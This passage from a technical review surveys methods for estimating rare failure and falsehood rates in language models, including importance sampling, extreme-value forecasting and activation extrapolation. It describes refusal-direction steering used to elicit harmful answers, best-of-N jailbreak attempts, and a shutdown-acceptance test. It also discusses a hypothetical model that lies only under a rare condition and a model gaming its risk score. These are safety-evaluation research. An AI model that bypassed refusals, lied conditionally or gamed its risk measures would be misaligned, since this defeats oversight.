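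Procedures that improve the proposal automatically can have this problem too. Owen estimated how often the larger of two independent standard normal numbers exceeds 6, which can happen through either number. He used the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly moves the proposal towards the hits it has already produced. The proposal moved towards the region where one of the numbers exceeds 6 and missed the other region, so the estimate was about half the true probability.

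A sample that is too small has a similar effect, even when the proposal covers everything. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) applies Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem to rare events and concludes that a sample well below the threshold size very probably gives too low an estimate. This happens because the sample is missing the draws that carry most of the weight. A developer can't calculate the threshold in advance, because it depends on where the unknown falsehoods are.

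### Searching for prompts in small models

Wu and Hilton introduced this estimation problem for language models in October 2024, with experiments in which they could check every estimate against a known answer. They used small transformers of one, two and four layers, and each target behaviour was again the choice of one particular next token. The prompts came from eight distributions, including English words, Spanish text, Python code and strings of capital letters after "He screamed:". They drew every token independently, which made the prompts gibberish but also made D(x) easy to calculate as the product of the token probabilities.

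For nearly every combination of model and distribution, they chose 256 target tokens. Each method could make about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls per estimate. With that many calls, ordinary sampling would usually produce no hits even for the most common targets, which appeared about once in 100,000 prompts. The true values came from 2³² prompts, which gave only about four hits for the least common targets, at about one in a billion, so those values are rough.

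Their first method, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), learns which tokens make the target more likely at each position in the prompt. It samples 256 batches of 256 prompts, drawing the first batch from the original distribution. For each batch, it runs the model and records the weight of every prompt that produces the target token. It then calculates the gradient of the target's logit with respect to the prompt, which approximates how much the logit would change if another token were substituted at a given position. Averaging the gradient over the batch gives each token a score s at each position, and the method blends this with the scores from earlier batches, giving older ones less influence. In the next batch, each token's probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(s/T), where T is a temperature that Wu and Hilton tuned. This is the same exponential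 tilt as in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, with T in place of β. The final estimate is the average over all batches.

ITGIS treats the positions as independent, so it can't account for two tokens that matter only in combination. If a model produced the target only when the last two tokens matched, changing how either position is sampled would not, by itself, make the target much more likely.

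Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole prompt instead. Its proposal is proportional to D(x) · exp(M(x)/T), where M(x) is the target's logit after the prompt x. There is no simple way to draw prompts directly from this distribution, so the method takes a random walk that visits prompts roughly in proportion to their probability under it. At each step, it picks a random position and uses the gradient to choose a promising replacement token. It accepts the change with a probability that depends on how likely the new prompt is under the proposal and how easily the walk could return to the old one. If it rejects the change, it counts the old prompt again. Wu and Hilton ran 32 walks at once and discarded the first third of each so that the walks had time to move away from their random starting points. They calculated the weights from the remaining 65,536 prompts.

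They scored each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate e, this is

p/e − ln(p/e) − 1.

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the true value. It penalizes low estimates more than high ones. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions.

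| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess represents ordinary sampling. The next two methods, which a later section covers, extrapolate from logits or activations without searching for hits. Both importance samplers did better on average at every model size. ITGIS was best on the one-layer model, the two were nearly equal on the two-layer model, and MHIS was clearly best on the four-layer model. Wu and Hilton think this is because a linear approximation describes larger models less well. Results also varied widely between distributions. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 for one set of structured prompts, compared with 2.30 for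 ITGIS, but ITGIS did better on Spanish text.

Even the best of these estimates are rough. Wu and Hilton report squared errors on a logarithmic scale, which for MHIS on the four-layer model correspond to a typical error of about a factor of five. The constant guess was typically off by a factor of 14.

The scores also reflect a correction that a developer couldn't make. The methods often estimated a probability of exactly zero, for which the loss is undefined, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other target tokens. A developer has no falsehoods with known tiny probabilities to fit such a formula to, and would have to use the zeros as they are.

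To apply either sampler to falsehoods, the developer would first need a formula for D(x) that covers real prompts. Wu and Hilton suggest drawing prompts from a separate generative model, which also gives the probability of each one. In place of the target's logit, the developer would need a score that rises as an answer gets closer to being false. A second language model could supply this score by grading the answers, much as Wu and Hilton propose asking GPT-4 whether code contains bugs. But the search would then favour prompts whose answers the grader mistakenly scores high, as well as prompts that produce falsehoods. It would also have to find at least one falsehood, because otherwise the estimate is zero.

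### Learning which questions a model gets wrong

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used larger models and a search that needs no gradients. They turned nine word problems based on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, into templates whose names and numbers could vary. Each template had roughly 100,000 versions, all with known answers. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b with low reasoning effort and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and collected 16 to 40 answers to every version. They could then simulate any sampling method from the stored answers and compare its estimate with a known failure rate. They counted a failure when the majority vote over K answers to the same question was wrong or tied.

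The failures were highly concentrated. In a template about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In a template about sweetened drinks, 86% of Qwen's failures occurred when the ratio of sugar to water ended in 1. In those cases, the model tended to convert the cup of water into 16 teaspoons needlessly. Gemini repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to find such values. The method starts with every value of every variable equally likely and draws N versions of the question. It keeps the failures, weights them as in ordinary importance sampling and calculates how often each value appears among them. The new proposal combines these frequencies, at 10%, with the old proposal, at 90%. After ten rounds, the method mixes in a share of the original distribution as a defence, then draws a final sample to calculate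 the estimate and its confidence interval.

The table shows how many times as many questions ordinary sampling needed as this method for an equally narrow interval, with the failure rate in brackets. A tenth of each final proposal came from the original distribution.

| Model and template | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, fruit harvest | 1.1 (0.87%) | 2.8 (0.13%) | 156 (0.095%) |
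| Qwen, fish lengths | 3.7 (0.15%) | 6.5 (0.090%) | 16 (0.061%) |
| Gemini, popcorn | 1.1 (5.5%) | 1.0 (3.4%) | 1.0 (2.6%) |

The savings grew with K in the first two rows because majority voting removes scattered mistakes and leaves the ones the model makes consistently. With 16 answers per vote, nearly all of Gemini's failures on the harvest template came from a single product, 35 × 43, which appears in 1 in 540 versions. On the popcorn template, the failures were spread out and the method saved nothing. Apart from the 156-fold saving, no combination of model and template saved more than about 17-fold.

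Kim and colleagues also selected the most efficient settings for each level of precision, and kept only those whose 99% intervals contained the true rate about 99% of the time. They could do this because they knew the true rate. Someone measuring an unknown rate would have to choose the settings in advance and might gain less efficiency.

"Five nines" in the title means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. The lowest rate Kim and colleagues measured from observed failures was 17 in 100,000. Some models had no failures on a template, including Gemini on five of the nine templates when K was 8. The cross-entropy method can't update the proposal after a round with no failures. Where a model had no failures on a template, they report an ordinary exact upper bound of 0.00053%.

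The developer with 3,000 clean answers also has no hits from which to start the cross-entropy method. Owen describes a way to start without any, provided that the event occurs when some continuous quantity exceeds a threshold. The method temporarily lowers the threshold until a small share of the sample exceeds it, learns from that share, and repeats. For falsehoods, the quantity could be the probability the model assigns to a known wrong answer, which the developer can calculate even when every sampled answer is true. A prompt where that probability is 1% is more informative than one where it is 1 in a billion.

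The templates would be fairly easy to adapt. A developer could take a database of officeholders, ask "In what year did {person} become {office}?", and check the answers with a program. But the falsehood rate here counts single answers, while the method worked best on majority votes. Kim and colleagues expect it to be less effective when K is 1, because the failures are then less consistent. The result would also apply only to the questions in the template. The method needs only the model's answers, so outside testers could use it without access to the model's internals.

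### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) keep the prompt fixed and change the model that answers it. They estimate the elicitation probability, which is the chance that an answer sampled from the model for that prompt shows the behaviour. For falsehoods, this is q(x). Most of their tests looked for harmful answers to 313 harmful requests.

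Testing each request once can make a model look much safer than it is. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of requests at temperature 0. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

To avoid sampling so many answers, they build a version of the model that misbehaves more often and draw answers from that. They run the original model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and average the activations for each group. The difference between the averages gives a direction associated with refusing. Removing part of each activation that lies along this direction, a technique called activation steering, makes the model refuse less often. They weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under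 the steered one.

That weight is the product of one factor per token, so it can vary enormously. If the two models' probabilities differed by 10% in the same direction at each of 200 tokens, the factors would multiply to about 190 million. To limit this, Angell and colleagues can blend the original model's probabilities into the steered model's at each token, and can switch to the original model after the first few tokens. After the switch, every factor is 1. They choose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point with a version of the cross-entropy method, using 10% of the requests.

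The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, the method could measure a probability of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 answers. An ordinary sample of that size would have only a 5% chance of containing even one harmful answer.

These comparisons provide little evidence that the method is accurate for rates far below 1 in 10,000, because Angell and colleagues left out requests that produced no harmful answers in 10,000 ordinary samples. For one request, they estimated that Phi-4 had a 5 in a trillion chance of giving a harmful answer, which is too small to check by ordinary sampling. If the steered model rarely gives the kind of harmful answer that the original would give, such an estimate could be much too low.

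Small changes in wording also made a large difference. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of almost every request. One paraphrase of the request estimated at 5 in a trillion had an estimate of 1.5 in 1,000. They also checked the effect on 100 requests with ordinary sampling, drawing 100 answers from Phi-4 for each prompt. Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to 5% of the original requests and to 31% of the paraphrases that the method had rated most harmful. A tiny estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence about paraphrases of it.

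One experiment by Angell and colleagues comes close to measuring falsehoods. They used 20 leading questions intended to produce hallucinations, such as one about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which doesn't exist. Ordinary prompts would rarely produce a hallucination, and they needed enough cases to check their estimates. To steer the model, they compared its activations when it invented details with those when it didn't. A second language model then judged whether each answer was coherent and contained fabricated details. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size. The advantage was smaller than in a parallel test for sycophancy, because hallucinations were more common on these questions and ordinary sampling already worked fairly well.

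Ordinary factual mistakes may be harder to sample this way. A model inclined to invent details might produce many falsehoods that the original model would almost never state, while missing the wrong date that the original occasionally gives. Switching models early may also help less, because a false date can come at the end of a long answer, whereas a refusal usually begins in the first few words. For models that reason before answering, the weight must also include the reasoning, which adds many more factors.

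The judge's mistakes also limit how low a rate importance sampling can measure. Reweighting gives an unbiased estimate of how often the judge would flag the original model's answers, including true ones it flags by mistake. If the judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 true answers to a prompt, the estimate for that prompt will tend towards at least 0.1%, however rarely the model states a falsehood. This probably matters less for harmful requests than for factual questions, because refusals are easy to recognize.

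The developer has access to the model's weights, which activation steering requires, and could apply the method to all 3,000 audit prompts. At 500 answers each, the grader would have to check 1.5 million answers. This would reveal prompts that the model answers falsely once in 10,000 tries, which the original audit almost certainly missed. But it would reduce only the uncertainty about answers to those 3,000 prompts. Even if the developer knew that q(x) was zero for all of them, the audit could still have missed a kind of prompt that makes up almost 0.1% of normal use and the model always answers falsely.

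## Can failures at large scale be forecast from small probabilities on each prompt?

A developer can sometimes forecast how a model will behave on 100,000 prompts from its probabilities of failing on 1,000, even if it answered all 1,000 truthfully. Unlike importance sampling, this doesn't require producing any falsehoods. The forecasts are rough, and they depend on the riskiest prompts continuing a trend visible among the prompts tested. If a model lies only on a rare kind of prompt that the audit missed, the forecast can be far too low without any sign of a problem.

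### What a true answer leaves out

A clean audit gives the same label to prompts with very different elicitation probabilities, but the developer can often tell them apart from the model's token probabilities. To find the probability of a wrong answer, the developer multiplies the model's probabilities for each token in that answer. If a wrong date consists of two tokens with probabilities of 1% and 5%, the model will give that date once in 2,000 tries on average. The calculation takes one run of the network and no sampling.

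The probability of one wrong answer in one wording is a lower limit on the total probability of a falsehood. Subtracting the probability of the correct answer from 1 gives an upper limit, but that limit also counts refusals and true answers worded differently.

Repeated sampling covers every wording but produces far more answers to grade. Even 100 answers to a prompt with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 would contain no falsehoods 99% of the time. More efficient estimators can help. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using its estimates of individual probabilities as inputs to a forecast, and the importance sampler of Angell and colleagues could also supply such estimates.

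### Extending a straight line

Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic published the main forecasting method in February 2025. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

A probability of 1 in 10,000 has a score of −2.22, 1 in 1,000 has a score of −1.93, and 50% has a score of 0.37. Every finite score corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1, so extending a line through the scores always gives a valid probability.

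The line comes from extreme-value theory, which describes the highest of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the highest value approaches one of three types. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the Gumbel distribution. If a Gumbel distribution has location μ and scale s, the chance that a score exceeds a high value ψ is

S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−exp(−(ψ − μ)/s)) ≈ exp(−(ψ − μ)/s).

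Taking logarithms gives a straight line, ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, where a = −1/s and b = μ/s.

They chose this type by analogy. A language model's average loss on new text falls roughly as a power law in the amount of compute used for training, and taking the worst of a larger set of prompts is a little like optimizing for longer. The analogy makes the choice plausible but doesn't prove that the scores follow a Gumbel distribution.

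They estimate a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation with ordinary least squares. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, infer from the published plots that the fit treats the i-th highest of m scores as having an i/(m + 1) chance of being exceeded.

Now let Q(n) be the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives

−ln n = a · Q(n) + b, so Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

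The 2025 paper prints ln n − b in this formula instead of ln n + b, although the line before it is correct. Schwarzer and Niekum's version has the plus sign.

Let p be the elicitation probability that the top 1 in n prompts meet or exceed. Suppose p is 1 in 10,000 for the top 1% of prompts and 1 in 1,000 for the top 0.1%. Then −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91, as n grows from 100 to 1,000. If ln(−ln p) follows a straight line against ln n, −ln p falls by a quarter of its current value with every further tenfold increase in n.

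| Number of prompts, n | −ln p | Forecast for the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1.23 | 29% |

In this example, a is about −8.0 and b is about −22.4. For 1,000 prompts, the correct formula gives 1 in 1,000, the value used in the fit, while the printed formula would give 97%.

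### Which forecast gives the falsehood rate?

The same line can be used to answer several questions, and the answers differ greatly. The table continues the example, on the assumption that the line describes all prompts, including the least risky ones.

| Quantity | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-prompt risk | Highest elicitation probability among n prompts | 2% for 100,000 prompts |
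| Behaviour frequency | Share of prompts with an elicitation probability above a threshold | 1 in 100 billion for a threshold of 50% |
| Aggregate risk | Chance of at least one falsehood if the model answers each of n prompts once | 54% for 100,000 prompts |

The falsehood rate, or average elicitation probability, is about 1 in 130,000 here, and about two fifths of it comes from the riskiest 0.1% of prompts. Of the three quantities, aggregate risk is the closest to the falsehood rate. If each prompt is a fresh draw, the developer can calculate one from the other with the usual formula for the chance of at least one falsehood in n answers. Worst-prompt risk can be low even when at least one falsehood is likely, because many small probabilities add up.

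Behaviour frequency equals the falsehood rate in one special case, when every question has two possible answers and the model runs at temperature 0. The model then gives the false answer whenever that answer's probability is above 50%, so the falsehood rate is the share of prompts above that threshold.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on harmful instructions and misaligned choices, not on falsehoods. In the first test, for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts meant to extract information about that substance. The elicitation probability was usually the probability of one fixed sentence of harmful instructions. Because the full sentence was usually very unlikely, for behaviour frequency they used the probability of a key word in it, given the words before that key word.

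They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts as an evaluation set to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. As a baseline, they fitted a log-normal distribution to −ln p using all the evaluation scores instead of only the top ten. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Straight-line fit | Log-normal fit |
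|---|---|---|
| Worst-prompt risk, harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, harmful key word | 0.80 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, harmful sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-prompt risk, misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of 50, but 72% of the worst-prompt forecasts for the harmful sentence were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Larger evaluation sets gave more accurate forecasts, and 86% of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

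The straight-line fit's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. A forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The log-normal fit's error in predicting behaviour frequency grew from 3.3 to 4.0 as the evaluation set grew from 100 to 1,000 prompts, presumably because most of the added prompts were ordinary ones that provide little information about the riskiest.

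The misaligned-choice test is closer to a test of falsehoods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions, such as whether it would accept a temporary shutdown, under 100,000 different system prompts (standing instructions that set the model's role). A developer could use true-or-false questions in the same way. The worst-prompt forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. But for many questions, the evaluation set already contained a system prompt that made the misaligned answer more likely than the alternative. When it didn't, which is the case where a developer needs a forecast, the errors were 14 points for the worst-prompt forecasts and 18 for the log-normal fit.

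Angell and colleagues object that the method relied on a handwritten output as a stand-in for harm. Jones and colleagues did run a smaller test without one, in which they sampled 100 or 500 answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing the key word anywhere. Their forecasts for the worst prompt were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that no later prompt would be worse than the worst one in the evaluation. This test went up to only 10,000 prompts, and the probabilities were high enough to detect by repeated sampling.

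### Ten scores and a bent tail

Even if the tail is perfectly straight, the best possible estimate of its slope from ten scores has a standard error of about a third of the slope. In the example, changing the slope by that much beyond the 1-in-1,000 point moves the forecast for 100,000 prompts from 2% to either 0.9% or 4%. The actual worst prompt also varies from one set of 100,000 to another. Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty range with their forecasts and list adding one as future work.

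The fit's forecasts also tend to be too high. Schwarzer and Niekum trace this to the highest evaluation scores. The fit assigns the highest of 1,000 scores a probability of 1 in 1,001, but its average probability on a logarithmic scale is about 1 in 1,800, so the line rises too quickly. They show that other ways of assigning these probabilities can remove the average error but not the random variation.

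If the tail is curved, a straight-line forecast has errors that better statistics can't fully correct. Jones and colleagues argue that the line is straight whenever the highest score tends towards a Gumbel distribution, but that condition isn't enough to justify a long extrapolation. The highest of many normally distributed scores also tends towards a Gumbel distribution, yet the logarithm of the scores' survival function keeps curving, so a straight line forecasts scores that are too high. If the tail is heavier than a straight line implies, the forecast is too low.

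The developer can check whether the line bends by fitting it to 300 of the 3,000 audit prompts and forecasting the highest score among the other 2,700. An accurate forecast would support the line only over that range. Jones and colleagues tested increases of up to about three powers of ten, because checking larger forecasts would have required millions of prompts. They expect the method to extend to billions of prompts with only slightly more extrapolation. However, going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is an increase of six powers of ten, compared with about three in their tests.

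Measuring the tail in stages avoids this long extrapolation. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) draw random prompts, keep those with the most severe responses, and make small changes to them to find new prompts whose responses are at least as severe. They repeat this until they reach the target severity, then multiply the shares kept at each stage to estimate the probability of a response that severe. If each stage keeps a tenth, five stages reach an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000.

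Their experiments measured excessively long and repetitive responses to prompts from an artificial distribution built from another model's token representations. They say the probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions and don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. A developer could apply this method to falsehoods by using the elicitation probability to measure severity. The search could still miss a separate group of risky prompts if no small changes lead to it.

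### Falsehoods on a kind of prompt the audit missed

Suppose the ordinary prompts follow the line in the example, but one prompt in 20,000 asks about a lawsuit against the model's developer, and the model lies on 90% of these. An audit of 3,000 prompts has an 86% chance of containing none about the lawsuit. In that case, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts and are the same as if the model never lied about the lawsuit.

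The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is still an elicitation probability of 2%, although those prompts will almost certainly include one at 90%. The true falsehood rate is about 1 in 19,000, seven times the rate calculated from the line. An audit that included a prompt about the lawsuit would probably have found a lie, so a clean audit makes this situation more likely.

This can happen even when the audit and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, as Jones and colleagues assume. They didn't test a change in distribution. A smooth tail is plausible for honest errors, since questions range gradually from familiar to obscure. It is less plausible for lies that depend on a specific condition, because a model could answer truthfully with near certainty until the condition appears.

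Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and measured the probability that a response began with an offensive word. The straight-line forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

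In the original misuse tests, by contrast, one-third of forecasts were too low. The prompts may explain the difference. Jones and colleagues generated all the prompts about a substance from a single set of instructions, while real conversations contain many kinds of request, some of them rare. The behaviours and models also differed, so we can't tell which factor mattered most. Neither study measured falsehoods, but a developer auditing real user prompts will probably face conditions closer to those in WildChat.

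Angell and colleagues report that they could reliably predict the worst risk on unseen prompts. They randomly assigned 30% of 7,725 paraphrases of harmful requests to an evaluation set, then used it to predict the chance that the highest risk among the rest would exceed various thresholds. Each request had 25 paraphrases, so nearly every request would have had some in both groups, and the test provides little evidence about new kinds of request. It also covers only a small increase in scale, because the unseen group was a little over twice as large as the evaluation set.

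If scores on common prompts contain no information about a rare kind of prompt, no formula can use them to forecast the scores on that kind. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the evaluation set, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. They tested this on a game in which a model must keep a password secret. Specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so an evaluation set of 44 usually contained none. Training reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60.

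Training can also improve a forecast by making the model worse. In one run without the usual safeguard against this, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer. The training set must also include examples of the rare kind of prompt, and a developer can't supply those for a kind of lie that nobody has thought of.

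### Asking the same question many times

Users can also send the same prompt repeatedly until the model fails. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast the share of harmful requests that produce at least one harmful answer in N attempts. As in the beta-binomial model for several answers to the same prompt, they assume that the chance of success per attempt, θ, follows a beta distribution across requests, with parameters α and β. The average chance that all N attempts fail is then

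E[(1 − θ)^N] = Γ(α + β) · Γ(β + N) / (Γ(β) · Γ(α + β + N)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For large N, this is approximately a constant times N^(−α). If α is 0.4, making ten times as many attempts cuts the share of requests that never succeed by about 60%, for example from 50% to 20%.

After n attempts on each request, Feng and colleagues estimate α from the number of successes. Writing F(n) for the share of requests with at least one success, their main forecast is

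F(N) = 1 − (1 − F(n)) · (n/N)^α.

Feng and colleagues tested their method on 159 harmful requests with three attack methods, two target models and two graders. From 100 attempts per request, they forecast the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as exact, had an error of 12.04 points. It predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed, so its forecasts are usually too low. In one case, the true share was 92.6%, the simpler method forecast 77.2%, and Feng and colleagues' method forecast 89.4%.

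Applied to falsehoods, the method would forecast how many of the audited questions would eventually get a false answer if users kept asking them. It wouldn't show how the model answers other questions, and Feng and colleagues caution that the fitted parameters apply only to the chosen set of requests. If the audit finds no falsehoods, the best-fitting beta distribution puts every question's probability of a false answer at zero, so the forecast is zero for any number of attempts. The developer could fit the distribution to token probabilities instead, but Feng and colleagues didn't test this.

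## Can a model's activations show how likely an unseen falsehood is?

Researchers have used the activations of small language models to estimate the probability of outputs that never appeared in their samples. Importance sampling can't do this, because it needs at least one prompt that produces the output. But the estimates were often wrong by a factor of ten or more, and the outputs were single tokens rather than falsehoods. A developer whose audit found no falsehoods could treat a high estimate as a warning, but a low one wouldn't justify lowering the upper bound of 0.10%.

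### Probabilities without examples

For some models, no feasible search would find a failing prompt. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into a string of 256 bits, and its designers made it infeasible to find a text that produces a chosen string. But the outputs behave like random bits, so we can easily estimate the probability of a chosen string as 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

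Suppose a model lies only when the hash of the prompt begins with 100 zero bits. No search would find such a prompt, but someone who understood the network's calculations could work out that about 1 prompt in 10³⁰ triggers the lie.

Activation extrapolation aims for the same result but requires much less understanding of the model. The developer runs the model on ordinary prompts, fits a probability distribution to its activations or logits, and uses that distribution to calculate the probability of values that would make the model give the output in question. This probability can be above zero even if none of the sampled prompts produced that output.

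Wu and Hilton's simplest version is Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD). For each sampled prompt, it subtracts the highest logit from the target token's logit. The difference is zero if the target has the highest logit and negative otherwise. GLD then fits a normal distribution to the differences, using their mean and standard deviation. If the mean is −10 and the standard deviation is 2, zero is five standard deviations above the mean, so the estimated probability of the model ranking the target highest is about 1 in 3.5 million.

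That figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution, gives about 1 in 1,500 for the same mean and standard deviation. That is over 2,000 times as high. Small measurement errors also matter. If the standard deviation were 1.8 instead of 2, the normal distribution would give a probability about 20 times lower.

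### Recombining activations

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) doesn't assume a particular curve. It grew out of an attempt to model the logits as normally distributed, but a normal distribution didn't describe the tails well, as Hilton (2025) explains in the talk *Low probability estimation*. The useful part of that attempt was splitting each activation in two.

QLD first runs the model on n random prompts and saves the last activations before the logits. It whitens them by subtracting the average and changing the coordinates so that each has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. It then looks for the shortest whitened vector that would make the model choose the target token. If the activations were normally distributed, this would be the most likely activation that produces the target. The direction of this vector is called d.

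QLD splits each whitened activation u into a part a along d and a part b containing everything else, so that u = a + b. It then combines every a with every b, including those from different prompts, to make n² synthetic activations. The estimate is the share of them that produce the target:

estimate = (number of pairs i, j for which aᵢ + bⱼ produces the target) / n².

65,536 prompts give about 4.3 billion pairs, but the software doesn't have to check each one. The logits are a linear function of the last activations, so for any b, the target has the highest logit only when a is in a certain interval. The software sorts the values of a once, then looks up how many fall in the interval for each b.

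This works because QLD splits one rare event into two more common ones. In the ideal case, an event with a probability of 1 in a billion needs an unusual a and an unusual b, each with a probability of about 1 in 32,000. A sample of 65,536 would contain about two of each, though almost certainly not both on the same prompt. If the event instead needed a 1-in-10 a and a 1-in-100-million b, the sample would probably contain no suitable b, and recombining wouldn't help. Wu and Hilton therefore chose d so that both parts would contribute roughly equally.

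QLD also assumes that a and b are independent, but whitening ensures only that they are uncorrelated. Suppose b is a single number, and a and b are each 1 or −1 on most prompts, but on one prompt in 1,000 both are 10 or −10. Each sign is independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, so a and b are uncorrelated. If the target has the highest logit only when both are +10, its true probability is 1 in 4,000. But QLD pairs values from different prompts, so both are +10 in only about 1 in 4 million pairs, and its estimate is 1,000 times too low. If the extreme values of a and b were just as common but never occurred on the same prompt, the true probability would be zero, but QLD would still estimate about 1 in 4 million. Collecting more prompts would make both estimates more precise but would not correct these errors.

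QLD and GLD did worse than importance sampling on Wu and Hilton's benchmark, but they need only a sample of prompts, while the importance samplers need a formula for the probability of each prompt. Both methods could therefore be used unchanged on more realistic prompts, according to *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary of the paper by the Alignment Research Center, the organization behind it. A developer could collect yes-or-no questions whose correct answer is "no", make "Yes" the target token, and estimate how often the model would choose it at temperature 0. Three thousand questions would give QLD 9 million synthetic activations.

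### Reaching a rare event in stages

Nikita Parulekar and Anqi Liu, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use a method called adaptive multilevel splitting instead of recombining activations. The method writes a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. Let s be the target token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens, so that the target wins when s is at least 0. With intermediate levels L₁ < L₂ < … < Lₖ < 0,

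P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ Lₖ).

Each factor is large enough to measure with a modest sample. If 40% of the sample passes each level, the estimated probability is about 1 in a million after 15 levels and about 1 in a billion after 23. Eshra and colleagues' search for long and repetitive responses, described in the previous section, multiplies probabilities in the same way but works with prompts.

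Parulekar and Liu's version, GA-AMLS, whitens the activations from 65,536 prompts and assumes that each coordinate follows a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom. It then takes 2,000 of the activations, sets the first level so that about 40% of them pass, discards the rest and copies those that passed until there are 2,000 again.

Each copy then takes 900 small random steps so that the copies don't stay identical. The steps tend towards activations that are more likely under the assumed distribution, and GA-AMLS rejects any step that takes s below the current level. It then sets a higher level and repeats the process until the level reaches zero. The estimate is the product of the shares that passed at each level.

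GA-AMLS still relies on the independence assumption, because it fits each coordinate separately. Parulekar and Liu argue that it at least makes the assumption explicit and easier to replace. GA-AMLS may also reach activations that no prompt could produce. QLD can too, because it combines parts of activations from different prompts.

### Why the best method depends on the scoring

Parulekar and Liu designed a loss that can score estimates of zero directly, without the correction that Wu and Hilton had to make. For a true probability p and an estimate e, the loss is

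p^(α−2) · ∫ (t − p) / (t + c)^α dt, integrated from t = p to t = e.

The small constant c keeps the loss finite when e is zero. α determines how much worse it is to estimate too low than too high. When α is 1.5 and c is negligible, estimates that are too high or too low by the same factor have the same loss, about 3 for a factor of ten and 59 for a factor of 1,000. When α is 2, the formula becomes Wu and Hilton's loss, apart from c. The loss is then 5.9 for an estimate 1,000 times too high and 992 for one 1,000 times too low.

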